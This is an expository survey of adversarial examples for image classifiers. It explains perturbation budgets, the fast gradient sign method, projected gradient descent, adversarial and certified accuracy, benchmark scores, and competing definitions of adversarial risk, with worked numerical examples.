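The condition that classes are well separated is essential. Suppose someone brightens an all-black image to all-white in 1,000 steps of 0.001, each well below 1/255. If no step that small could change the label, the black and white images would have the same label. The rule can hold around natural images if there are gaps between the classes, but it can't hold everywhere unless the classifier gives every input the same label.

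The first premise is also slightly too strong, because rounding doesn't remove every small difference. Brightness values of 100.4 and 100.6 on the 0-to-255 scale are a fifth of a step apart, but they round to 100 and 101. Two almost identical scenes can therefore produce files that differ by a full step at many pixels. A good classifier should also tolerate that difference, which suggests a radius of a full step.

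### How tiny changes add up

A linear score can respond strongly to changes that are individually negligible. If no number may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

δ = ε·sign(w), so that w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and weights of average size 0.1, changing one input by 1/255 moves the score by about 0.0004. Changing every input by that amount, each in the worst direction, moves it by 3,072 × 0.1/255 ≈ 1.2. With the 268,203 inputs of a 299 × 299 colour image, the score moves by about 105.

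Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, approximates the loss J as linear around x and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input number, and the attack uses only the signs of these rates. At (3, 1) both signs are negative. With ε = 1 the attack reaches (2, 0), where the score is 1, still positive, so the class does not change. With ε = 1.2 the score is 8 − 1.2 × 7 = −0.4 and the class changes, as expected, since 1.2 exceeds the minimum ℓ∞ distance of 1.14. For a two-class linear model, this single step is the worst possible change in the ℓ∞ ball. For a network it only approximates the worst change, and later attacks take many smaller steps.

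On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear model that told 3s from 7s. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the changed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the method's perturbations, measured in ℓ2, were about five times as long as DeepFool's. But the method was designed for ℓ∞, and they used one ε for all images, chosen so that 90% were misclassified. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how close the method comes to the minimum ℓ∞ distance.

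The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Rounding an image to fewer levels also changes nearly every number, but in directions unrelated to the weights, so most of the effects on the score cancel. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, random noise within an ℓ∞ ball must typically be on the order of √n times larger than the worst-case change to change the label. They also tested the network VGG-19 on 8,000 ImageNet photographs, and most kept their label even when heavy rounding, such as to 3 bits, visibly distorted them.

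Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept the formula ε‖w‖₁ but reject the explanation drawn from it. They argue that if the number of inputs grows while weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the original score w·x grows in proportion to ε‖w‖₁, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but per pixel it hardly changed (0.16 and 0.155).

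They also constructed two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images ignores the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which makes the image look halfway between the classes to a person too. Having many input dimensions is therefore not enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable. Its weights also have to respond to something other than what people use to tell the classes apart.

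### From sensor precision to visual similarity

The precision argument is about what a device records, and a person's eyes may be more or less sensitive than the device. A scanner that stores each pixel as either black or white discards differences that anyone can see. For ordinary 8-bit images, the precision of the device and the sensitivity of the eye roughly match, since a one-step change in pixel value is hard to see. The argument's three premises don't include this fact about human vision.

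Taken literally, the argument also rules out attacks on stored 8-bit images. These files can hold only whole steps, so if every value must change by less than one step, no value can change. An attacker must either feed unrounded numbers directly into the network or change values by at least a full step. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 by changing only the lowest bit of each value, a difference they call impossible to detect visually.

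At this scale rounding can undo an attack, whereas it rarely affects a sign attack with ε = 0.1. Carlini and Wagner treat brightness as continuous while they search, then round to whole levels. If rounding spoils the result, they adjust one value at a time until the attack works again, which always succeeded in their tests. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

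Budgets larger than the precision of the image file need a different justification, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave one for MNIST in the same paper. Their ε = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, far above that precision, but they noted that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 on preprocessed images and gave no separate reason. The 8/255 budget of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also exceeds the precision of the file.

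Arguments from 8-bit precision do not justify budgets like these. The budgets rest on the claim that people still see the same thing, which requires evidence about people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that even changes observers might dismiss as flaws in the picture can also affect human judgements.

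Tanay and Griffin describe the MNIST perturbations as clearly perceptible. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the pattern that fools the linear model had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin point out that it resembles an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. The attack still counts as fooling the classifier because people can read the digits at an epsilon of 0.25, regardless of the sensor.

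### Three distances for one image

By 2016, Szegedy and colleagues had used ℓ2, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for ℓ∞, and Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had argued for ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner reported all three, partly because existing attacks used them and partly because they wanted to test defensive distillation, whose developers had claimed security under ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, and it had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time under each distance, with perturbations only slightly larger than on undefended networks. On MNIST, the average perturbation rose from 16 to 19 pixels in ℓ0, from 1.76 to 2.2 in ℓ2 and from 0.16 to 0.18 in ℓ∞.

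Reporting several distances also reveals how much a comparison depends on the choice. These are their average distances for undefended networks, with the wrong label chosen at random:

| Images | ℓ0 (pixels) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |

The ImageNet network seems harder to fool than the CIFAR-10 network by ℓ0 and ℓ2, but easier by ℓ∞. The measures disagree because ImageNet pictures are larger. Changing 410 pixels alters about 0.5% of an ImageNet picture, while changing 13 pixels alters 1.3% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Dividing the ℓ2 distances by √n gives 0.0019 for ImageNet and 0.006 for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet network seems easier to fool, as it does by ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner caution against comparing the raw figures across models.

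On MNIST, the ℓ0 perturbations, which change a few pixels a lot, were visible, whereas almost all the ℓ2 perturbations left the digit looking the same as the original.

Tanay and Griffin object that ℓ∞ ignores how many pixels change. Changing only the top-left pixel by ε moves an image the same ℓ∞ distance as changing every pixel by ε, though the two results don't look equally different from the original. Under ℓ2, changing all 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image by ε moves it about 518 times as far as changing one. Tanay and Griffin call ℓ∞ "reasonable but arbitrary" and use ℓ2 instead, though they consider the choice of little practical importance beyond the direction of the attack.

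The objection matters more when ε is large. If ε is so small that the sensor discards a change to one pixel, it also discards the same change to every pixel, so the precision argument requires ignoring how many pixels changed. If each value can change by eight steps, the sensor records the changes, and a person may overlook one altered pixel but notice a pattern spread across the whole picture.

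## The epsilon-ball definition and adversarial accuracy

A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe, because a better search might still find an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore began with the guarantee that a robust classifier should satisfy and used it to work out how to train and attack one.

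### A guarantee over a whole region

The definition starts with a set S of allowed perturbations, which covers everything the attacker may do to an input. The classifier's worst-case loss is

ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and E for the average over inputs x and true labels y drawn from the data. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The defender looks for the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

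The attacker's half of the problem was familiar. Biggio and colleagues had also optimized a score within a distance limit, and the fast gradient sign method tries to find the maximum loss in one step. But those attacks, like the search of Szegedy and colleagues, each produce a single changed input. The worst-case loss depends on every point in the region, including points that no attack has tried, so a low enough value rules out adversarial examples there.

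How low the worst-case loss ρ must be depends on the loss function, which is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the true class. If the classifier picks another class, p is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. An attacker can therefore cause errors on at most a fraction ρ/0.69 of inputs. For example, the limit is 10% of inputs when ρ is 0.069.

In the two-feature example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the worst point in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (3, 1) is again (2, 0). Its score is 1 and its loss is 0.31, which is below 0.69, so the classifier labels every point in the square correctly. With a radius of 1.2, the worst loss is 0.91, at the corner (1.8, −0.2), which the classifier mislabels.

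The same formula gives a training method, adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm replaces the examples with the worst allowed versions it can find and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maxima are exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily if the network was large enough. Some small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate.

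None of this determines S. Mądry and colleagues wrote that for images it should capture perceptual similarity. They used the ℓ∞ ball, which earlier work had treated as a natural choice, and named more comprehensive notions of similarity as an important direction for future research. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used the same worst-case loss with the set

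Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε}

They called this the most common choice and a standard benchmark. They listed rotations, shifts and smooth distortions of the image as alternatives, and wrote that the "right" set of perturbations depends on the domain. Their paper is best known for a theorem about the conflict between robustness and standard accuracy.

Like any fixed budget, Δ rests on the assumption that the label y stays the same throughout the ball. It also gives every input a ball of the same shape and size.

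### From loss to errors

Adversarial accuracy replaces the loss with a plain count of right and wrong. At budget ε it is the share of inputs for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

The ball includes δ = 0, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong never counts toward adversarial accuracy, which therefore can't exceed standard accuracy. The two are equal at ε = 0.

An attacker can't easily search for errors with this count, because a small step usually leaves the label unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks therefore try to maximize the loss instead. With two classes this makes no difference, because the loss rises exactly when the score of the true class falls. With more classes, the point with the highest loss may be correctly labelled even though the ball contains an error.

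Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example that works out as follows for ten classes. Suppose the attacker can reach two points:

| | Probability of true class | Highest other probability | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| Point B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises the loss chooses A, where the classifier is very unsure but still right, and misses the error at B.

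Robey and colleagues' remedy is to maximise the margin, which is a wrong class's score minus the true class's score. Biggio and Roli's maximum-confidence attack maximises the same quantity. The attacker runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. If the largest margin in the ball is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. This holds only for the true maximum, and a gradient search can stop short of that whichever quantity it maximises. On leading CIFAR-10 defences, the resulting attack matched AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that has become the standard test. The defender can still train on the ordinary loss, because it is an upper bound on the error and reducing it also limits the error.

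### The link with minimum distance

As noted earlier, a list of exact minimum distances gives the accuracy at every budget. To write this as a formula, let d(x) be the minimum distance for a correctly classified input x, and 0 for an input that is already wrong. Then

adversarial accuracy at ε = the share of all inputs with d(x) > ε.

To prove this, suppose first that d(x) > ε. Every point in the ball is closer to x than the nearest wrongly labelled point, so the classifier labels the whole ball correctly and x counts toward adversarial accuracy. If d(x) ≤ ε, the nearest wrongly labelled point is in the ball, so x doesn't count. The treatment of ties between classes matters only when the ball just touches the decision boundary. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, treat a tie as a failure, as in the proof above, while Robey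 and colleagues do not.

Take five inputs. The classifier already gets one wrong, and the other four have minimum distances of 0.5, 0.9, 1.14 and 2. (The third of these is the point (3, 1) from the running example, under ℓ∞.)

| Budget ε | Inputs with d(x) > ε | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 1.2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2.1 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

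The denominator matters when comparing papers. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define the attack success rate over the inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. If a classifier gets four of five inputs right and an attacker can succeed on two of those four at ε = 1, the attack success rate is 50%. Adversarial accuracy is 40%, which is the standard accuracy times the share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack (0.8 × 0.5).

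### One budget or the whole curve

Plotting adversarial accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the standard accuracy and never rises. A benchmark with a fixed budget measures one point on this curve. Suppose a second classifier also gets one of the five inputs wrong, but has a minimum distance of 1.1 on each of the others. At ε = 1 it scores 80%, twice the first classifier's score. At ε = 1.2 it scores 0%, while the first still scores 20%.

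Adversarial training can produce a network whose accuracy drops sharply just beyond the ε used in training. This happened with the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for ε = 0.3. Someone who saw only its accuracy at 0.3 would not know how close the network was to failing.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimated whole curves for 30 published defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found several that cross. Under ℓ2 at the usual budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network beats another by 70.3% to 58.9%, but the second overtakes it at larger budgets. When they ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ they found only one pair that changed places at budgets above the usual one, so the standard ℓ∞ rankings look more stable there.

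To avoid choosing an ε, they rank defences by the area under the curve. They divide each defence's area by that of a hypothetical classifier that has, on each input, the largest minimum distance of any defence in the comparison. The area under the curve equals the average minimum distance. For the five inputs above, both are (0 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.14 + 2)/5 = 0.908. The ranking therefore shares the weakness of average distances described earlier. A defender who knows the attacker's limit still needs the value of the curve at that limit.

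A curve also covers only one norm. The defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 scored 66.7% with a budget of 8/255. It scored 62.7% under ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5, but only 7.8% under ℓ1 with a budget of 12.

An overall percentage also doesn't show which inputs fail or how small a perturbation makes them fail. Jung and Szyller tried to create especially fragile inputs by mislabeling 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They chose images that a reference network placed near a decision boundary and gave each the label of the runner-up class. They then trained a network with Mądry and colleagues' method. Among the mislabeled images whose false label the network had learned, a perturbation within 8/255 restored the original label for 91.1%. Under the same limit, attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.8% of the time.

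The average can therefore be good even when a group of inputs is very fragile. The experiment doesn't measure how many such inputs an ordinary dataset contains, because the planted ones were chosen to be fragile and then mislabelled. The network had also learned from many correctly labelled images of the same classes, which would tend to shift its predictions for the planted ones toward their true labels.

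### Searching the ball with projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues' attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one large one. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every number by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
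4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, or outside its valid range, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points if there is time.

If any run reaches a wrong label, the input doesn't count towards adversarial accuracy. In one formula, with Π for the projection, each step is

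xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL)).

For the input (3, 1) with ε = 1.2 and α = 0.5, a run that happens to start at (3.4, 1.2) goes like this:

| Step | Point after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| start | (3.4, 1.2) | 10 |
| 1 | (2.9, 0.7) | 6.5 |
| 2 | (2.4, 0.2) | 3 |
| 3 | (1.9, −0.2) | −0.1 |
| 4 | (1.8, −0.2) | −0.4 |

The third step would take x₂ to −0.3, but the projection returns it to −0.2. After the fourth step, the run is at the worst corner of the square, and further steps leave it there.

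Unlike a linear score, a neural network's loss has many local maxima, so a PGD run can end at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues examined this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist where such attacks rarely reach.

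Their results for one MNIST network, with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, show how the measured accuracy depends on the effort put into the search:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Every row uses the same network and images. Without adversarial training, a network of the same design had 99.2% standard accuracy, and a single gradient-sign step reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

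On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. In 2017 these were the best results against such a broad set of attacks, as far as Mądry and colleagues knew.

### What attacks and certificates prove

Accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, because an attack can prove that an input fails but not that it passes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this point about the scores on today's leaderboards in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Curves built from minimum-distance attacks are also upper bounds, because these attacks overestimate the distance. If an attack on the five inputs finds a distance of 1.3 for the one whose true minimum distance is 1.14, the accuracy at ε = 1.2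 appears to be 40% instead of 20%.

The bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tested only with the fast gradient sign method and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes the true adversarial accuracy is at most 10%.

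Checking every point in the ball is not an option. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of one small MNIST image at more than 10²⁰⁰. A certificate avoids the enumeration with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label of a given input. Certified accuracy, in the definition used by *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is the share of test inputs for which a verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower bound, because an input without a proof may still be safe. The true value lies between the two:

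certified accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

One kind of certificate uses a bound on how fast the score can change. If the score can fall by at most K per unit of distance, then an input with score m keeps its label up to a distance of m/K. In the running example under ℓ∞, K is the dual norm of the weights, which is 7, so m/K is 8/7 ≈ 1.14, exactly the minimum distance. A neural network's score changes faster in some places than in others, so a single K that holds everywhere usually gives too small a radius. Lipschitz-based methods, which design networks to have a low K (the Lipschitz constant), lead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

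Another kind of verifier follows the whole ball through the network, tracking the range of values each unit can take. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x₁), and the score is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The units always cancel, so the score is 0.5 everywhere. But if x₁ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, a verifier that keeps only a range for each unit must allow for the first being 0 while the second is 1. Its lower bound on the score is then −0.5, so it can't certify the input even though the input is safe.

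Maleki and colleagues reduce this kind of error by adding constraints that tie selected pairs of units together. Their method certifies at least as many inputs as linear relaxations, which treat each unit separately, and at most as many as the slower semidefinite relaxations, which constrain all the units jointly. Complete verifiers can decide every case for networks built from units like these, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with network size.

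A third approach, randomised smoothing, replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the label the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The certificates are for ℓ2 balls and apply only to the smoothed classifier. They hold with high probability because they are based on a finite sample of noisy copies.

The two bounds can be close. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists one small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, which leaves only 0.4% of the test images undecided. The tradeoff is a standard accuracy of only 44.73%. The leaderboard lists only the upper bound for its most robust networks.

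Mu and Lim point out that the order of two classifiers under attack may differ from the order of their true adversarial accuracies, since one may be harder to attack with the method used. To prove that one classifier is more robust than another, its certified accuracy must exceed the other's accuracy under attack. The small certified network is provably more robust in this sense than the next entry on the leaderboard, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to 29.35%, but there is no such proof for the order of the top entries.

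Scionis and colleagues suggest that developers save time by dropping a new defence if a quick attack already puts its curve below that of an established defence, because more searching can only lower the new curve. This is sensible in practice, but the established curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it too.

Jung and Szyller observe that the two kinds of claim also fail in different ways. A single counterexample inside a certified ball refutes the certificate. An adversarial accuracy of 70% already means that the model fails on 30% of the inputs, so one more adversarial example lowers the figure slightly without refuting the claim.

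### Current scores

The best score on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 and trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its standard accuracy is 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the 45.8% they reported with PGD. This suggests that their attack was already close to the best available for that kind of network.

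Other early estimates were less reliable. One defence's adversarial accuracy fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under a more persistent search. Several entries that score above 90% on unmodified images have an adversarial accuracy at or near 0%.

Even the first-place ranking in the table depends on the attack. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack that replaces this operation with a smoother function when computing gradients lowers the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust model because it compares models by their AutoAttack scores. The lower figure is the better estimate of adversarial accuracy because the stronger attack found actual errors on images where AutoAttack found none.

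Bunzel's averages for the 186 defences on the leaderboard's four tracks put the leading score in context:

| Images | Budget | Defences | Mean standard accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

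CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. The ImageNet score is for a ball of half the radius, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss based on differences between scores. It also runs a minimum-distance attack and a random search that needs no gradients. To test whether a better mixture exists, Scionis and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to divide a fixed number of passes through the network among a pool of minimum-distance attacks. They tuned the mixture on 17 defences and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images per defence.

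With 12,000 passes per image and the usual ℓ2 budgets, the new mixture was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 defences and lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Under ℓ1, it was at least as strong on 10 of the 13. Under ℓ∞, it was at least as strong on only 5, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. The ℓ∞ scores thus seem close to the limit of current gradient attacks, but some published ℓ2 scores are probably a little too high.

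Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's strength against the best result from their whole pool of attacks, rather than the true minimum distance, which is unknown. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so their scores can overstate the robustness of a defence that makes its gradients uninformative. A score from 1,000 images is also only an estimate for all images of that kind, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when the score is near 50%.

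### Counting how much of the ball fails

Under adversarial accuracy, an input fails whether the classifier mislabels a single point in its ball or half the ball. Probabilistic robustness separates these cases by passing an input if the classifier mislabels at most a share κ of its ball, where κ is a small tolerance such as 1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this as a balance between average-case and worst-case performance.

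In the running example with ε = 1.2, the ℓ∞ ball around (3, 1) is a square with sides of 2.4 and an area of 5.76. The wrongly labelled part is a triangle at the lower left corner with an area of about 0.0067, or 0.12% of the square. The input therefore passes with κ = 1% but fails the test for adversarial accuracy.

An evaluator can estimate the share by drawing random points from the ball, without gradients or knowledge of the classifier's weights. But a finite sample can't establish with certainty that the share is below κ. In the example, 100 random points would miss the triangle about 89% of the time. The evaluator must therefore accept a second tolerance, α, for the chance that the conclusion about κ is wrong. Mu and Lim object that the result is hard to interpret, because it is a probability about a probability, and that both tolerances need a justification. Their alternative, tower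 robustness, is based on the tower law, by which averaging within each group and then across the groups gives the overall average. It uses hypothesis tests to give the estimate statistical guarantees.

A share of the ball measures resistance to random changes, which Franceschi and colleagues found to be far weaker than worst-case changes when there are many features. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 equally weighted features and the ℓ∞ budget is ten times the minimum distance of some input. A random point in the ball changes the label only if its score is 9.6 standard deviations from the average, which happens less than once in 10²⁰ draws. The input therefore passes the probabilistic test for any κ that an evaluator could check by sampling, even though a worst-case change needs only a tenth of the budget to make it fail the adversarial test.

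## Which label the prediction is compared with

Adversarial accuracy compares every prediction in the ball with the true label of the original input. Other definitions use a different label. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions into three kinds by the label they use.

Let h be the classifier and c the function that gives the true label. An attacker who has changed x into x′ succeeds under the

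- prediction-change condition if h(x′) ≠ h(x), which means that the classifier's output has changed;
- corrupted-instance condition if h(x′) ≠ c(x), which means that the output differs from the original input's true label;
- error-region condition if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), which means that the output is wrong for the changed input itself.

The term "corrupted instance" implies that x′ is a damaged copy of x, from which the classifier should still recover the label of x. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

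Diochnos and colleagues place the definition from Szegedy and colleagues under the prediction-change condition, because Szegedy and colleagues search for a new label and leave the true one out of their formula. Mądry and colleagues use the corrupted-instance condition, as do Tsipras and colleagues. In their loss, L(θ, x + δ, y), the label y stays fixed while δ varies.

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some x′ within the budget meets the chosen condition. Both this risk and the average minimum distance therefore depend on the condition. Under the corrupted-instance condition, adversarial risk is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy.

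All three conditions agree if we assume that the classifier labels the original input correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), and that every input within the budget has the same true label as the original, so that c(x′) = c(x). Each condition then compares h(x′) with the same label. The second assumption alone is enough for the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions to agree with each other.

With two classes, there are six ways for the conditions to disagree. The table lists them below the standard case, in which all three count a success:

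| What happens between x and x′ | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right prediction becomes wrong, the truth stays the same | success | success | success |
| The truth changes and a right prediction changes with it | success | success | – |
| The truth changes and a right prediction stays as it was | – | – | success |
| A wrong prediction stays wrong, the truth stays the same | – | success | success |
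| A wrong prediction becomes right, the truth stays the same | success | – | – |
| A wrong prediction stays as it was, the truth changes to match it | – | success | – |
| A wrong prediction and the truth both change, so it is still wrong | success | – | success |

Biggio and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a mixture of a 3 and a 7. If people read the result as a 7, the second row describes it. A stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues counts x′ only if it meets both the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions. It also subtracts the errors the classifier makes without an attack.

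### A perfect classifier with a risk of 62%

Diochnos and colleagues compared the conditions on a simple kind of rule, "all of these bits are 1". Suppose an input is a list of ten bits, with all 1,024 lists equally likely. The true label is 1 if all ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The classifier has learned exactly this rule, so h = c. An attacker may flip up to five bits.

The prediction-change risk is a matter of counting:

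- The list of ten 1s has the label 1, and a single flip changes it. That is 1 input.
- A list with one to five 0s has the label 0, and flipping those 0s changes it. There are 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 637 such inputs.
- A list with six or more 0s is too far from the list of ten 1s. There are 386 of these.

The risk is therefore 638/1024, or about 62%. The corrupted-instance risk is the same, because the classifier is right about every original input. The error-region risk is zero, because the classifier gets no input wrong. The average minimum distance is about 5 flips under the first two conditions and infinite under the error-region condition.

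The contrast is sharper for a classifier that always outputs 0. It is wrong about only one list, the one with ten 1s.

| Classifier | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 62.3% | 62.3% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 62.3% |

Under the error-region condition, the attacker can turn any of the same 638 inputs into the one list that the constant classifier gets wrong. An evaluator using either of the other conditions would choose the constant classifier over the true rule.

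### A long learned rule and a short true one

The first two conditions can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm, Find-S, on random lists of 100 bits. Find-S starts with the rule "all 100 bits are 1". For each training example labeled 1, it removes from the rule every bit that is 0 in that example.

Suppose the true rule requires only 20 particular bits to be 1. About one random list in a million then has the label 1, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one, and the learned rule still requires all 100 bits to be 1. The learned rule is almost always right anyway, because both rules give nearly every list the label 0.

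A typical list has 50 zeros, 10 among the 20 bits that matter and 40 among the other 80. The attacker has to flip all 50 to change the prediction, but flipping the 10 that matter is enough to make it wrong. The true label becomes 1, while the classifier still outputs 0 because of the 40 remaining zeros. This is the third row of the table of cases.

Diochnos and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each length of true rule. For true rules of 20 to 99 bits, the average distance was about 50 flips under the first two conditions. Under the error-region condition, it was about half the length of the true rule, or about 10 flips for a 20-bit rule. At 100 bits, the starting rule is the true one, so the error-region distance is infinite.

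The gap depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. A second algorithm, limited to rules of at most 8 bits, gave almost the same distance under all three conditions once the true rule had 20 bits or more. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the error-region distance grows with the length of the shorter of the two rules, which in this case is the learned one. The other two distances grow with the length of the learned rule, regardless of the true rule.

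Random bits are very different from photographs, and rules this simple leave many inputs close to inputs with a different true label. The experiment therefore shows how much the measures can differ, but it doesn't establish the size of the difference for an image classifier.

### Constant in the ball and exact in the ball

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions under names that describe what the classifier has to do:

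constant in the ball: h(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball around x

exact in the ball: h(z) = c(z) for every z in the ball around x

Each definition's risk is the share of inputs for which its requirement fails. Neither risk bounds the other. If the true label changes inside some balls but the classifier's output doesn't, the constant-in-the-ball risk can be zero while the exact-in-the-ball risk is positive.

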